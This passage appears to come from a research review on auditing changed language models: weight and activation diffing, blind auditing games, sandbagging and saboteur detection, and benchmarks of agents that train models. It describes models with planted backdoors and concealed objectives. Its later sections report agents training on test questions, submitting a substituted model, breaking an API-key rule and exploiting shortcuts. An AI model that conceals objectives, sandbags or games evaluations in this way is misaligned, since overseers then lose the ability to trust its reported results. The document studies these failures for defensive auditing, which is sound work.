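Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, look for the same kind of bias in the logits. For a token v after a text x, they calculate

Δ(v, x) = new logit − old logit

At each position in a set of ordinary texts, the method picks the K tokens with the largest increases. It then counts how often it picked each token and returns the K most frequent.

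Suppose the vocabulary has five tokens, K is 2, and the texts are "The museum opens at", "I finished my essay and" and "The train leaves from". The logits are invented.

| Token | Old logit, museum | New logit, museum | Difference, museum | Difference, essay | Difference, train |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nine | 6.0 | 6.1 | +0.1 | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| { | −2.0 | 0.4 | +2.4 | +0.3 | +1.8 |
| city | 0.5 | 1.7 | +1.2 | −0.1 | +0.9 |
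| great | 1.0 | 0.7 | −0.3 | +1.6 | +0.2 |
| lovely | 0.0 | −0.2 | −0.2 | +0.8 | +0.1 |

The two largest increases are "{" and "city" for both the museum and train texts, and "great" and "lovely" for the essay. The method returns "{" and "city" because each appears for two texts, while "great" and "lovely" appear for only one. The new model leans towards writing structured commands about cities even when nobody asks for them. Its written answers would hardly show this, because after the museum text the probability of "{" rises only from 0.03% to 0.33%, and both models almost always write "nine".

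Counting has missed a second change, the new model's taste for praise. Kocher and colleagues also use non-negative matrix factorization, which can separate such changes. It starts from a matrix M with one row per text and one column per token, which keeps only the largest increases and sets everything else to zero. It then looks for two smaller matrices without negative numbers, W and H, such that M ≈ WH. Each row of H is a group of tokens that rise together, and W gives the strength of each group in each text. With the tokens in the order of the table, the example splits exactly:

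- Museum: (0, 2.4, 1.2, 0, 0) = 1.2 × (0, 2, 1, 0, 0)
- Essay: (0, 0, 0, 1.6, 0.8) = 0.8 × (0, 0, 0, 2, 1)
- Train: (0, 1.8, 0.9, 0, 0) = 0.9 × (0, 2, 1, 0, 0)

One group is about commands and the other about praise. Real data never splits this neatly, but on a model trained on false facts about cakes and code comments, the factorization produced one group of baking words and another of mostly programming words. Another group was mainly fragments in capital letters from the headings of the training documents.

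On versions of Qwen3 1.7B trained on text about baking cakes, Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than the Activation Difference Lens, and an agent given those tokens scored higher. This held whether the training data was all about cakes or contained twice as much ordinary text as cake text. The comparison covers only one planted topic, and it somewhat favors Diff Mining because it decoded words from the lens with the method that Minder and colleagues had found to be the weaker of their two.

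A harder test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, and then to hide them. A single pass over web text produced tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs, including "Kotlin" and "chocolate". However, Kocher and colleagues already had the list of beliefs when they matched tokens to it. An auditor without the list who saw "chocolate" would have a good lead, but would still have to discover that the model expects higher scores for recipes that contain chocolate.

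### Building a shared dictionary of features

A crosscoder extends the sparse autoencoder to two models at once. It turns both models' activations into a single list z of active features, then rebuilds the old model's activation as W_old z and the new model's as W_new z. Each feature therefore has one vector in each model. If these vectors have lengths d_old and d_new, the ratio

d_new / (d_old + d_new)

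is about 0.5 for a feature that both models use equally and close to 1 for one that belongs to the new model alone.

Standard crosscoders tend to find shared features, because a feature that helps to rebuild both models' activations reduces the training error more than one that helps with only one. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserved some of the dictionary for each model. They compared Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen3-8B, which have different designs, and found a feature for Chinese Communist Party positions only in Qwen and one for American exceptionalism only in Llama. On artificial data where the real differences were known, their version found more of them than a standard crosscoder but usually raised more false alarms. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider that a good trade for safety work, where missing a real difference is worse than spending time on a false alarm.

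A narrow fine-tune is harder to analyse because it changes the activations very little, so a crosscoder can ignore the change and still rebuild both models well. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, added a second error term for this case. If a and b are the old and new activations, the term is

‖(b − a) − (W_new − W_old) z_Δ‖²

where z_Δ contains only the features outside the shared part of the dictionary. The network now pays a direct penalty for failing to predict the difference. Kassem and colleagues also had each model answer 100,000 prompts, then ran both models on all the answers, which made the effects of fine-tuning more prominent in the data.

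Delta-Crosscoder and two older crosscoders were tested on ten models of 1 to 9 billion weights, with the same four kinds of planted behaviour that Minder and colleagues used. A method succeeded if it found a feature that changed the planted behaviour when strengthened or weakened, and if the examples that activated the feature most strongly fitted that behaviour. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, and the older crosscoders on six and four.

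The crosscoder scored about the same as the Activation Difference Lens on false facts and emergent misalignment, tied with it on the guessing game, and did worse on subliminal learning. The comparison is rough because the lens had an agent that could question the models, while the crosscoder's grader saw only a fixed set of examples. By default, the crosscoder's training data also included the fine-tuning data, which a checker may not have. Leaving that data out did not change the overall result.

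In the misaligned models, the method found a feature that controlled harmful advice and, beyond the planted behaviour, another that controlled refusals. Strengthening the refusal feature made both the old and the new model refuse harmless requests. A checker who found this feature would know to test refusals, even if the fine-tune was supposed to be about finance.

As a control, Kassem and colleagues compared two identical copies of a model. All the ratios for non-shared features fell between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method produced no false difference. This is the easiest possible control. A harder one would compare a model with a harmless fine-tune of itself.

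A new feature may also come from the text the dictionary was trained on rather than from the fine-tune. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes changing the text and the model in separate stages, so that the checker can see which one altered a feature. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) instead trains an adapter that lets a fine-tuned model answer questions about its own weight changes. A checker would still have to test whether the answers are true.

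### Are the test models too easy?

Most of these results come from models trained on one narrow subject, and such models may be unusually easy to read. Minder and colleagues raised this objection to their own results. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no readable trace, and more realistic training for a particular field left a weaker one. When they compared a false-fact model with the version from before its chat training, the agent still identified the planted topic about as well, even though the difference between the two models now included all of chat training. This suggests that the planted traces are stronger than those of most real changes.

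Mixing ordinary web text into the training data weakened the traces. Even one ordinary document for every ten about the false facts reduced them considerably. With equal amounts of each, the agent's average score no longer exceeded 2 in any setting. But in Llama 3.2 1B, the model whose traces faded fastest, belief in the false facts also weakened noticeably, so there was less to find. Minder and colleagues advise mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the planted behaviour.

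Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, separated the two effects. They trained 61 small models in seven ways, each to show one of three harmless habits, such as mentioning submarines whenever the subject is military. They tuned the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. They then tried four ways of reading the models, including an activation oracle, a language model that answers questions about another model's activations.

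Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data did not reliably make the habits harder to find. The oracle's accuracy fell substantially in two of eight comparisons, rose substantially in two and stayed about the same in four. Other changes to the training had more effect. Habits were often harder to find when the data was part of the model's original preference training, and harder still when a model of another design had learned them from the first model's answers. The oracle identified 41% of habits in directly trained models and 16% in models that learned from another model's answers.

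Access to the original model improved the results wherever the tools worked at all, which supports the basic case for diffing. But Szablewski and colleagues concluded that a score on models built one way is weak evidence about models built another way.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, add that narrow training does not always leave readable traces. They planted biases about patients' sex, age and race in Llama-3.1-8B. The words decoded from its activation differences almost never pointed to these biases, even when no chat data was mixed into the training. Mixing in chat data left a new trace by making bulleted lists more common in the models' reasoning. The researchers therefore advise against mixing in chat data by default, and recommend training on preferences between answers and then moving the weights part of the way back towards their original values.

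Damage from training may also hide a planted behaviour. Among 19 of the models from *The Model Organism Lottery*, those that had kept more of their general knowledge were easier to read with one common tool. This is only a correlation, and it was reversed for one of the medical biases.

The objection is weaker for the function-calling adapter than for a general chat model, because the agent probably trained the adapter on a narrow dataset. But the strongest trace would come from function calling, which the agent has already disclosed. If a few examples in that dataset teach the model to pay a certain supplier, the other examples dilute their trace. A tamperer could weaken it further by mixing in ordinary data or by training on another model's answers.

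### What a clean diff leaves open

In a third test, both methods that Kempf and colleagues compared missed a planted behaviour. Other researchers had fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B to assume that the user is a woman. The model did this when asked what to wear to a wedding, but both methods reported only general faults, such as shorter and more repetitive answers. Only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were likely to bring out the assumption. Kempf and colleagues then collected 200 answers from each model to each of those 57 prompts and still found no significant difference, because the prompts hardly ever triggered the behaviour.

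Methods that use the model's internals also depend on the choice of text. In the 52-belief model, one false belief was that answers in Spanish score higher if they contain a colour word. Colour words topped the Diff Mining list when Kocher and colleagues used multilingual text, but not when they used English web pages. The methods' success rates on planted behaviours are also weak evidence of how often they miss others, because researchers can count misses only for behaviours they already know about.

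Even a perfect diff would show only what changed. If the original model gave dangerous medical advice and the new one gives the same advice, the diff would not show that fault.

The company could first check the function-calling adapter with Diff Mining, which takes little compute. With the recommended settings, it would run both models on 1,000 texts and compare their logits at 30 positions in each. It should expect tokens such as brackets and function names. If it also found a cluster of words about medicine or flattery, it would know what to test next. The backdoor would be more likely to show up if the texts included the company's own orders and invoices, which mention suppliers by name, but it could still be there even if no supplier appeared among the tokens found.

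## Blind audits of models with planted changes

Researchers who test a diffing tool usually know what they planted, but a checker who receives a changed model does not know what to look for. Blind audits come closer to the checker's situation. One team trains a behaviour into a model, and auditors, who can be people or AI agents, try to find it without being told what it is. Because the first team knows what it planted, it can mark the auditors' findings right or wrong, which nobody can do for an ordinary model.

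The results depend heavily on the rules, especially whether auditors can see the training data and weights, and whether some models are unaltered. If every model has a planted behaviour, the audit measures how often auditors find one but not how often they would raise a false alarm about an unaltered model.

### The first auditing game

Samuel Marks and co-authors at Anthropic described the best-known auditing game in "Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives" (2025). The planted objective was to get high scores from reward models, which rate answers during training in place of humans. The researchers first trained a language model on invented documents about 52 flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit many of these flaws and conceal that it was doing so. The model also exploited flaws that appeared only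 in the documents, which suggests it had learned a general objective and not just a list of habits.

Four teams investigated the model. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to provoke odd behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find the objective. This one failure doesn't show how much the access mattered, because the teams also differed in skill.

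The training data was also unusually revealing because it described the objective in plain words. An auditor who noticed too much chocolate in the model's recipes could search the data for "chocolate" and find a document explaining why, whereas no such document would exist for an accidental side effect of fine-tuning.

AI agents have since replayed the game many times, which human teams can't do once they know the answer. According to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent found the objective in only 13% of attempts. Agents tended to fixate on early hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Success again depended on searching the training data and using interpretability tools. The agents may do worse on new cases, because Anthropic had also used this game to develop them.

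Chatting with the model became less useful as it got better at concealing its flaws. In the original game, when the model was made to continue a text about "the assistant", 11.4% of samples revealed something about the flaws. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model on Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. There, the same method revealed almost nothing once the model had been trained to resist questioning.

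### AuditBench

One planted objective is not enough to compare auditing tools. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess, making one model for each combination.

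The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also had an extra tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any was right. The table gives the average success rate for some of the configurations.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion: the model continues raw text outside the chat format, and a helper model writes many such texts | 58.0% |
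| User sampling: the model writes the user's next message, again with a helper | 53.2% |
| Prefilling: the auditor fixes the first words of the answer, again with a helper | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations by Petri, an automated testing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

Text completion, user sampling and prefilling were no better than plain chat when the agent didn't have the helper model. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never used it.

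A tool can produce good evidence when tested alone and still not help an agent, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. Some tools distracted the agent. Honesty steering, for example, made models report faults they did not have, and the agent spent its time on these false leads. In other runs the agent had the right evidence but formed no useful hypothesis from it. For a model that cheats on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the test answers, a sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of such problems, but agents kept asking general questions about puzzles. The agent, Haiku 4.5, is much weaker than the best agents of late 2026, so the gap may have narrowed since.

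How a behaviour was planted mattered as much as the tool. Averaged over all tools, agents succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned the behaviour from documents and had the weaker concealment training, but in 22.2% on models that had learned it from conversations and had the stronger concealment training. On that harder group, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points, and tools that read the model's activations did slightly worse than chat. Access to weights therefore helped little by itself. None of the configurations included the training data or a comparison with the original model, although someone checking a proposed change will often have both.

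Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained a LoRA adapter on hundreds of fine-tuned models with known behaviours, so that adding it to another fine-tuned model makes that model describe its own behaviour. The adapter reached 59% on AuditBench, compared with 53% for the next-best tool in their tests. On the rebuilt reward-model game, it revealed 16 of the 52 flaws but never the objective that connected them. It also often reports behaviours that a model does not have. This barely lowers its AuditBench score, because every model in the benchmark has a planted behaviour and the agent gets ten guesses.

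### Games with unaltered models

Including unaltered models makes the auditor's job harder. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run by the UK AI Security Institute in which some models were harmless and others had learned to sandbag, meaning to do worse on a test than they could. One sandbagging model also had unrelated odd habits, added to mislead the auditors. Ten detection methods failed to identify the sandbagging models reliably.

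Shenoy and colleagues later tried their adapter on two of the sandbagging models, and 33.0% of the answers described something like sandbagging, compared with 15.8% of the answers from similar models that do not sandbag. A single such answer therefore only about doubles the odds that a model is sandbagging.

Auditors did better when the planted behaviour was blatant. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data. They also included two versions without this training. An automated agent ran about 2,100 test conversations. A researcher who did not know which versions were saboteurs then had two hours to study the results, and classified all five correctly.

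The automated agent's summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had recorded clear sabotage by the other two and usually scored those conversations correctly, but averaging over all the conversations hid this evidence. The researcher found it by reading the highest-scoring conversations. The saboteurs had not learned to hide from an audit, and some stated their intentions in their reasoning, so this result is weak evidence about whether an audit would catch a careful saboteur.

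### An auditing agent for fine-tunes

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, gave their auditor the fine-tuning dataset and the models from before and after training. This is close to what someone checking a proposed change would have. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4, could use these tools in any order:

- read single training examples
- have another model summarize the whole dataset in chunks
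- put the same question to the old and the new model
- run a benchmark of 330 harmful requests, either unchanged or rewritten to fit a pattern in the dataset
- run Python code, for instance to decode text

In a typical successful audit, the agent reads some examples and notices a pattern, such as an odd phrase at the start of certain messages. It then uses that phrase in a harmful request to both models. If only the new model complies, the fine-tune has probably weakened its safeguards. The agent then gives the fine-tune a risk score from 0 to 10, and the operator chooses the score that triggers an alarm.

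Egler and colleagues audited eight harmful and five harmless fine-tunes 20 times each. Most training examples in the harmful datasets looked harmless on their own, so ordinary content filters would have missed the danger. The table shows how often audits of the harmful fine-tunes raised an alarm, at two false-alarm rates on the harmless ones.

| What the auditor could use | Detected at 1% false alarms | Detected at 5% false alarms |
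|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Training examples | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Questions and examples | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Questions, examples and rewritten benchmark | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| The same, plus dataset summary | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| The same, plus dataset summary and Python | 56.2% | 60.1% |

Questioning both models was almost useless without the dataset, because the auditor needed it to write questions that fitted the particular fine-tune.

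Adding Python made almost no difference to detection at a 5% false-alarm rate. At a 1% rate, detection rose from 4.2% to 56.2%, but that jump is probably due to the small sample. With only 100 audits of harmless fine-tunes, a 1% rate means one false alarm, so one or two unusually high scores can move the alarm threshold a long way.

Repeating the audit helped more reliably. Ten agents that could only inspect the dataset and question the model reported to an eleventh, which investigated further and gave the final score. This setup detected 49.4% of harmful fine-tunes without a false alarm, compared with 5.6% for a single agent with the same tools. A single audit of this kind cost about $1, while the average fine-tune cost $120, so running several is affordable.

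The company with the function-calling adapter could run this auditor, since it has a dataset and both models. If some examples name the supplier that triggers the backdoor, the auditor might notice the name and test it on both models. But if the agent removed those examples from the copy it sent, the auditor would have to rely on questions alone, which hardly ever worked.

### How many alarms would be correct

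Eight of the 13 fine-tunes in the experiment were harmful. The share would be far lower in ordinary use, so most alarms could be false even with an accurate auditor. Suppose a company audits 10,000 proposed changes, of which one in 200 is harmful, using the best configuration's 56.2% detection rate and 1% false-alarm rate. The auditor would flag about 28 of the 50 harmful changes and about 100 harmless ones.

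| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful changes | 28 | 22 | 50 |
| Harmless changes | 100 | 9,850 | 9,950 |
| Total | 128 | 9,872 | 10,000 |

Only 28 of the 128 alarms, or 22%, are correct, and 22 of the 50 harmful changes pass. If p is the share of changes that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of correct alarms is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f) = (0.005 × 0.562) / (0.005 × 0.562 + 0.995 × 0.01) ≈ 0.22

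If one change in 20 were harmful, about 75% of alarms would be correct.

The audit would still save a lot of work, because people could find more than half of the harmful changes by examining 128 instead of 10,000. It is much less useful for showing that a change is safe, because a clean result lowers the chance that the change is harmful only from one in 200 to about one in 450.

These figures are also uncertain, because one false alarm in 100 audits is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.03% to 5.4%, at 95% confidence. Over that range, the share of alarms that are correct falls from about 92% to about 5%. The actual uncertainty is larger, because the 100 audits covered only five harmless models.

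Some of the false alarms pointed to real problems. A fine-tune on Kashmiri text, which Egler and colleagues counted as harmless, sometimes made the model answer requests that it should have refused. Flagging that fine-tune is a false alarm if the goal is to catch deliberate attacks, but the finding is useful to anyone checking for side effects.

### From planted behaviours to real ones

Planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural side effects because they usually come from narrow training, which can leave readable traces, and because auditors often know there is something to find. Researchers also rarely check how realistic their altered models are. According to Wang and colleagues, Marks and co-authors reported how often their model showed the planted behaviour, but not whether training had damaged its general abilities or made its activations unnatural.

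Planted behaviours may also be harder to find than accidental side effects. Many models with planted behaviours have been trained to deny them, whereas models with accidental side effects have not. Planted behaviours vary in strength, and a faint one may be hard to find. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) filtered the AuditBench models by how clearly each showed its planted behaviour, and ran their experiments on seven.

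Researchers have begun to test auditing methods on changes that nobody planted. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) collected 213 fine-tuned models that people had published for other purposes. They measured how much more or less willing each model was than the original to help with 13 kinds of harmful request. They then trained an improved introspection adapter to make a model report whether it had become safer, riskier or neither.

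In the hardest test, both the models and the kinds of request were new to the adapter. It was right 56.3% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 51.9% for Gemma3-12B, compared with 48.4% and 51.0% for always giving the most common answer. The adapter did better on a measure that gives equal weight to all three answers, but its reports on unfamiliar side effects would still be a poor basis for accepting a model.

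Kane and colleagues had more success with a method that tests for one suspected behaviour at a time. They train a small part of a LoRA adapter on blatant examples of the behaviour and measure how quickly the model learns it. A model that already has the behaviour in a hidden form should need less training. Qwen3.6-35B sometimes claims to have run code that it did not run, though the researchers' ordinary test prompts never revealed this. Training only 5% of the adapter's parameters produced 64% as much fabrication as full training did. The same limited training did not make the model lash out at users or recommend hard drugs, two behaviours that an earlier large search had not found in it. The method needs examples of the behaviour, so it can't reveal a side effect that nobody suspects.

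A failed search is weak evidence that a model has no hidden behaviour. Kane and colleagues built five models that misbehaved only when the prompt indicated that nobody would review the answers. Ten prompting attacks produced the bad behaviour no more often in these models than in harmless controls.

How much a clean audit result lowers the probability of a hidden behaviour depends on how often the audit finds such behaviours when they exist. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of hiding a harmful behaviour, and the audit never reports one that isn't there. If the audit finds 58% of hidden behaviours, as the best tool in AuditBench did, a clean result lowers the chance to about 4.5%. If it finds 22%, the average for the hardest group of models, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 8%.

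A company can estimate its usual audit's detection rate on its own models by planting behaviours in some copies, mixing them with clean ones, and auditing them all. The estimate applies only to behaviours like the planted ones.

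## Tests of agents that train models: are the reported gains real?

Audits look for behaviour the submitter did not mention. The claimed effect needs a separate check, because an agent that trains a model usually also measures and reports the improvement. In several recent tests, agents trained models or designed training methods, and researchers then checked whether the gains were real.

### PostTrainBench

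*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents nearly the same job as in the function-calling case. An agent receives one of seven benchmarks and a base model, which can continue text but has not been trained to follow instructions. It has ten hours on one H100, a processor used for AI training, to raise the model's score. It starts without code or training data but can search the web. It can run the scoring script on the test questions any number of times, but it must not train the model on them. A full test pairs each benchmark with each of four base models, which have 1.7 to 4 billion weights, for a total of 28 runs.

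The overall score is a weighted average. Each benchmark's weight is proportional to

1 / (official model's score − base model's score)

where the official model is the developer's own instruction-tuned version. On function calling, the official models average 85.0% and the base models 1.5%, a gap of 83.5 points. On AIME, a mathematics competition, the gap is only 27.5 points, so each point gained there counts about three times as much.

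The table shows some of the results from March 2026, in percent.

| | Overall | Function calling | School mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base models, question only | 7.5 | 1.5 | 20.4 | 12.8 |
| Base models, with worked examples in the prompt | 18.1 | 1.7 | 45.0 | 31.5 |
| Best agent (Claude Opus 4.6) | 23.2 | 75.9 | 41.0 | 24.7 |
| Official instruction-tuned models | 51.1 | 85.0 | 87.0 | 71.5 |

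The best agent tripled the base models' score, but putting a few worked examples in the prompt achieves about two thirds of that gain without any training. Rank and colleagues point out that base models often give correct answers in the wrong format, which either training or examples can fix.

Function calling accounts for the agent's entire remaining lead. The benchmark has a weight of 0.0746, so the agent's 74.2-point advantage on it adds 5.5 points to the overall score, which is more than the 5.1-point lead. On the other six benchmarks combined, the agent's models did slightly worse than base models with examples in the prompt. The results support the claim that the agent taught the models to answer in the right format and to call functions, but not the claim that it made them better at mathematics.

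The most striking single result was also in function calling, where GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89%, compared with 67% for Google's official version of the same model. Google had built a general-purpose assistant, while the agent worked only on this benchmark. The 89% was also far above the agent's average of 30.8% on function calling across all its runs.

That average is low partly because the agent often trained on the test questions, and runs caught doing this receive the base model's score. The 89% therefore presumably comes from a run that passed the check. The public copy of the benchmark has a part labelled "train" that contains the test questions, and the agent used it with three of the four base models. The label may have misled the agent, but training on the test questions inflates the score just as much by mistake as on purpose.

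Scores have risen quickly since March. Clark reports in *Import AI 468* that by August, Claude Opus 5 had reached 34.1% and Claude Fable 5 had reached 41.8%. Locus, a system from the startup Intology that organizes Opus 5's work, had reached 44.7%. The benchmark's developers verified the Locus result and checked it for cheating.

On a variant without the ten-hour limit, Locus used more than 4,000 hours of H100 time and scored 51.6%. Together, the models it trained beat the official version of Qwen3-1.7B, but this compares a set of models trained for particular benchmarks with one model that has to handle all of them.

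### How agents broke the rules

The instructions for PostTrainBench forbid agents to train on test data, change the scoring script, or fine-tune any model other than the one provided. After each run, another language model reads the agent's code and checks whether the agent put test data in the training set or substituted a different model.

In an extended evaluation, this judge raised 23 flags for test data, spread over five agents. They fell into four groups:

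- Some agents downloaded the test questions and trained on them directly. MiniMax M2.5 repeated a set of science questions ten times, and a comment in its code stated that the purpose was to overfit.
- Some copied test questions into datasets that they described as synthetic. In one case, Opus 4.6 changed the names of the functions in coding problems but kept the logic and the test cases.
- Opus 4.6 also looked up which function-calling questions the model had failed and wrote training examples aimed at those failures.
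- Opus 4.6 used a public dataset that contained problems derived from the coding benchmark.

The judge also caught Kimi K2.5 submitting the official instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-1.7B in place of a model it had trained. Kimi's own attempts had produced garbage, and it wrote in its code that it had made the substitution.

In the record of one run, the researchers found another violation, which the judge's instructions did not cover. GPT-5.1 Codex Max had a key to OpenAI's models that it was allowed to use only for scoring. Two and a half hours into the run, it noted that it must not use the key to generate training data. At about seven hours, after several failed attempts at training, it did so anyway. Rank and colleagues think the rule was probably no longer in the text the agent could see.

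Opus 4.6, the best-scoring agent in March, also received the most flags, with 12 in 84 runs, eight of them on the coding benchmark. Rank and colleagues take this as a sign that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat. That may be true, but the evidence for a trend is weak, since Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score and no flags.

It is not always clear what counts as cheating. An agent is allowed to read the test questions and write training examples of the same general kind, but writing examples aimed at particular questions the model had failed led to a flag. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, distinguish training on the test data from training on the test task (using knowledge of the task to prepare a model for it). They don't consider training on the test task malpractice, but they show that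 it distorts comparisons between models. Gemma's 89% would therefore be a poor measure of the agent's skill relative to Google's engineers even if no test question had leaked.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

An agent can also submit a training method instead of a trained model. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 the open research problem of training a strong model using labels from a weaker model that makes many mistakes. The weak model stands in for people who must one day supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

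They measured success by the "performance gap recovered":

(trained strong model − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model)

Each term is an accuracy on test data. Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would be right 80% of the time if it learned from correct labels. If the strong model reaches 64.6% after learning from the weak model's labels, the method has recovered 0.23 of the gap. If it reaches 79.4%, the method has recovered 0.97.

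On a dataset where the model predicts which of two chat answers people prefer, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered at most 0.23. Nine agents working in parallel recovered 0.97 within five days. The agents used 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

The agents never saw the correct labels. They sent predictions to a separate server, which returned the score, and they could do this as often as they liked. They therefore chose their method using test set scores, and the 0.97 doesn't establish how well the method would do on other data.

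Some agents raised their scores in ways that had nothing to do with the research problem and that none of the researchers had predicted. Agents found accidental patterns in the data, for example that the most common answer to a mathematics question is often correct. They trained models with many random seeds and built on whichever scored best. They worked out some hidden labels from changes in the returned score. On a coding dataset where the model had to judge whether programs were correct, the agents ran the programs instead. When the researchers patched the environment, the agents found new shortcuts.

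The researchers had chosen the chat dataset for the main experiment because it was harder to exploit. To test whether the agents had discovered anything more general, they applied two methods developed on that dataset to the mathematics and coding datasets. They allowed themselves to adjust settings such as the learning rate, but not the methods. The best method worked on both new datasets. The other worked on mathematics but failed on coding because it relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much worse for code.

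The researchers also tried one of the agents' best methods on Anthropic's production systems with Claude Sonnet 4. It had recovered 0.78 of the gap in the original experiment. In production, it improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

This method corrects weak labels by combining them with the strong model's own opinion. Suppose the weak model says that people prefer answer A, and it is right 70% of the time on comparisons like this one. If the strong model gives A only a 20% chance, the combined probability is

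(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 0.37

so the corrected label favours B. But if the strong model gives A and B equal chances, the combined probability is just the weak model's 70%, and the label stays the same. On the production data, the strong model's opinions were too faint to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they asked for those opinions in the wrong way, since they tried only a forced choice between A and B. The method might still work in production, but the good score on the small models was not evidence that it would.

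The transfer tests were possible because people could still understand the methods. Wen and colleagues spent much less time understanding and verifying these methods than they would have needed to invent them. They expect such methods to become harder to understand and verify if agents are rewarded only for results.

### BaitBench

Neither experiment can show how often agents take a shortcut when one is available, because nobody knew in advance which shortcuts existed. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) plants a known shortcut in each of three prediction tasks. Agents write a program that predicts one column of a table from 50 others. They can test the program on a public test set, and the researchers then test it on a hidden set where the shortcut no longer works.

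In the first task, each row comes from a source, such as a user or device. The number to predict is the sum of a general pattern, a fixed offset for each source, and random noise. Every source in the public test also appears four times in the training data, so a program can do well on that test by averaging the source's values in the training data. The hidden set contains only new sources.

The general pattern accounts for about 40% of the variance, the device offset for another 40%, and noise for the remaining 20%. If the total variance is 1, the typical errors are roughly as follows.

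| Program | Public error | Hidden error |
|---|---|---|
| Learns the general pattern | √(0.4 + 0.2) = 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Looks up the device, or predicts the overall average if the device is new | √(0.2 + 0.2/4) = 0.50 | 1.00 |

The lookup program appears much better on the public test, but on new devices it is no better than predicting the same number every time.

In the near-duplicate task, which has no device names, each public test row has four near-copies in the training data with exactly the same value to predict, so a program can find the closest copy and repeat its value. In the third task, the labels are coin flips, unrelated to anything else in the table. An honest agent should report that it can't do better than 50%. Any higher score comes from luck or from fitting the public test's particular labels.

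Two language-model judges examined 1,258 runs by seven agents and on average classified 57.1% as reward hacking. The rate was 82.5% on the device task, 72.5% on the near-duplicate task and 16.3% on the coin-flip task. Opus 4.6 had the highest overall rate, 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 the lowest, 20.8%, largely because it often logged no experiments. These agents are older than the best ones of late 2026.

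The 57.1% can include cases where the agent did not mean to cheat, because the judges' instructions also count "ordinary optimization" that happens to produce a program with the flaw. Using device names is good practice if a company will only ever see the same devices, and half of the agents' instructions did not mention the problem. For someone deciding whether to accept a change, the agent's intention matters less than the fact that the reported improvement disappears on new data.

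The rate was also higher when an honest solution was harder to find. It fell from 70.7% with 100 rows of data to 47.9% with 100,000, though it did not fall on the device task. With 100 rows, the device and near-duplicate tasks contain only 20 distinct devices or originals, which is too few to learn how 50 columns affect the result, so a lookup is almost the only way to improve the score.

The gap between public and hidden scores clearly separates the runs classified as reward hacking from the others. On the coin-flip task, accuracy fell by a median of 25 percentage points in the reward-hacking runs and half a point in the rest. The judges saw both scores, so the gap doesn't independently confirm their decisions.

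### What each safeguard caught

These experiments tried several ways of preventing or detecting false gains.

| Safeguard | What it prevented or caught | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in the prompt | Some direct training on test data | Most planted shortcuts |
| A language-model judge | Leaked test data and a substituted model | Violations outside its instructions |
| A limit on submissions | Shortcuts that need many scores, if the limit is very strict | The same shortcuts at any practical limit |
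| A test on deliberately different data | Shortcuts that work only on the original data | Shortcuts that also work on the different data |
| Wholly new datasets | A method that did not carry over to code | Side effects outside the task |

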